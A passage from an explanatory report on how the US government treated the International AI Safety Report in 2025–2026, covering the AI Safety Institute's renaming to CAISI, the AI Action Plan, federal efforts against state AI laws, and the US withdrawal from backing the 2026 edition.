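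These assessments show that the plan's supporters and critics could argue about its treatment of risk without disputing the science. They mainly disagreed about how much the federal government should do about the risks, which the Report leaves to policymakers to decide.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, a month before the administration published the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the government's main testing body, the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, which houses the body, does not mention the Report in its note on the change. Kyle had cited the Report when he renamed Britain's institute four months earlier, but Lutnick's department evidently saw no need to.

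The new name reflects a change in policy. Under Biden, the Commerce Department said in a speech that "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released". The Action Plan contains no such condition. Much of the technical work continued, however, because the plan gives CAISI a large part in testing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. It also gives CAISI new tasks, such as checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

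Below the level of national strategy, the Report is most likely to have influenced the Commerce Department, which supplied the American member of the Report's panel and housed the testing centre. Officials there could have used the Report in briefings or in designing tests, a conceptual use that would leave no public record. However, no federal agency is known to have cited the Report in guidance or test results published in 2025, and the 2024 taskforce shows that the department was already testing for many of the same dangers.

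### Federal moves against state AI laws

States rather than Congress wrote most of the American rules on frontier models in 2025. The German Marshall Fund counts seven states that introduced bills similar to the laws of California and New York. Federal opponents of such laws first tried legislation. House Republicans proposed in May to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the proposal.

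The Action Plan took a more limited approach later that month. Federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state laws interfered with its powers. The Action Plan also said that the government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not define "prudent" or name a law that qualified.

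On 11 December Trump went further, ordering the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. The order's main argument is that fifty different sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups. Opponents of New York's RAISE Act had made a similar argument, which does not require a view on how dangerous AI is. The order does not name the Report.

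The order still matters to the Report's influence because SB 53 is the clearest case of the Report's content reaching an American statute, through the California working group. If the federal government succeeded in overturning that law, it would undo that influence without having disputed any of the evidence.

### American backing for the two editions

The January 2025 edition names Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department as the American member of the advisory panel. The experts finished reviewing the evidence under Biden, and the Report came out nine days after Trump took office. Its list of supporting countries therefore reflects what the Biden administration had agreed to, not the Trump administration's view of the findings.

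The new administration was still taking part in the project in July 2025, the month when the White House published a plan that left it out. The British government's list of panel members for Bengio's next edition, updated on 4 July, names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel for AI and technology at the Commerce Department. According to the list, the panel will "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". In October, the first Key Update still gave the number of countries represented as 30.

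American officials were less visible in other international discussions of AI safety. Uma Kalkar, who helped to organise such events, told Axios (2025) in September that they had "U.S. presence", but "not necessarily always government presence". She denied that the US government was ignoring AI safety.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, does not list the United States among the countries that nominated panel members. Bengio's web page for the report counts 29 nations, down from 30 in 2025, and the United States is the only one that left. Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back the new edition. He said it had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

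The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. Officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have wanted to avoid another international commitment, as the United States had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The first explanation is somewhat less likely because Bengio and his colleagues had narrowed the new edition to emerging risks. It no longer covered bias or environmental damage, two subjects on which the administration's views differed most from the Report's. The remaining subjects, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, were closer to the concerns in the Action Plan. The American comments on the drafts could show which explanation is right, but they are not public.

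In *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, the critic equitablefutures interpreted the decision as a refusal to join an "international scientific consensus" on the risks. This overstates what a signature would have meant, since panel members gave only technical feedback and the Report records many disagreements among scientists. American participation also continued after the decision. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American universities helped write the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second.
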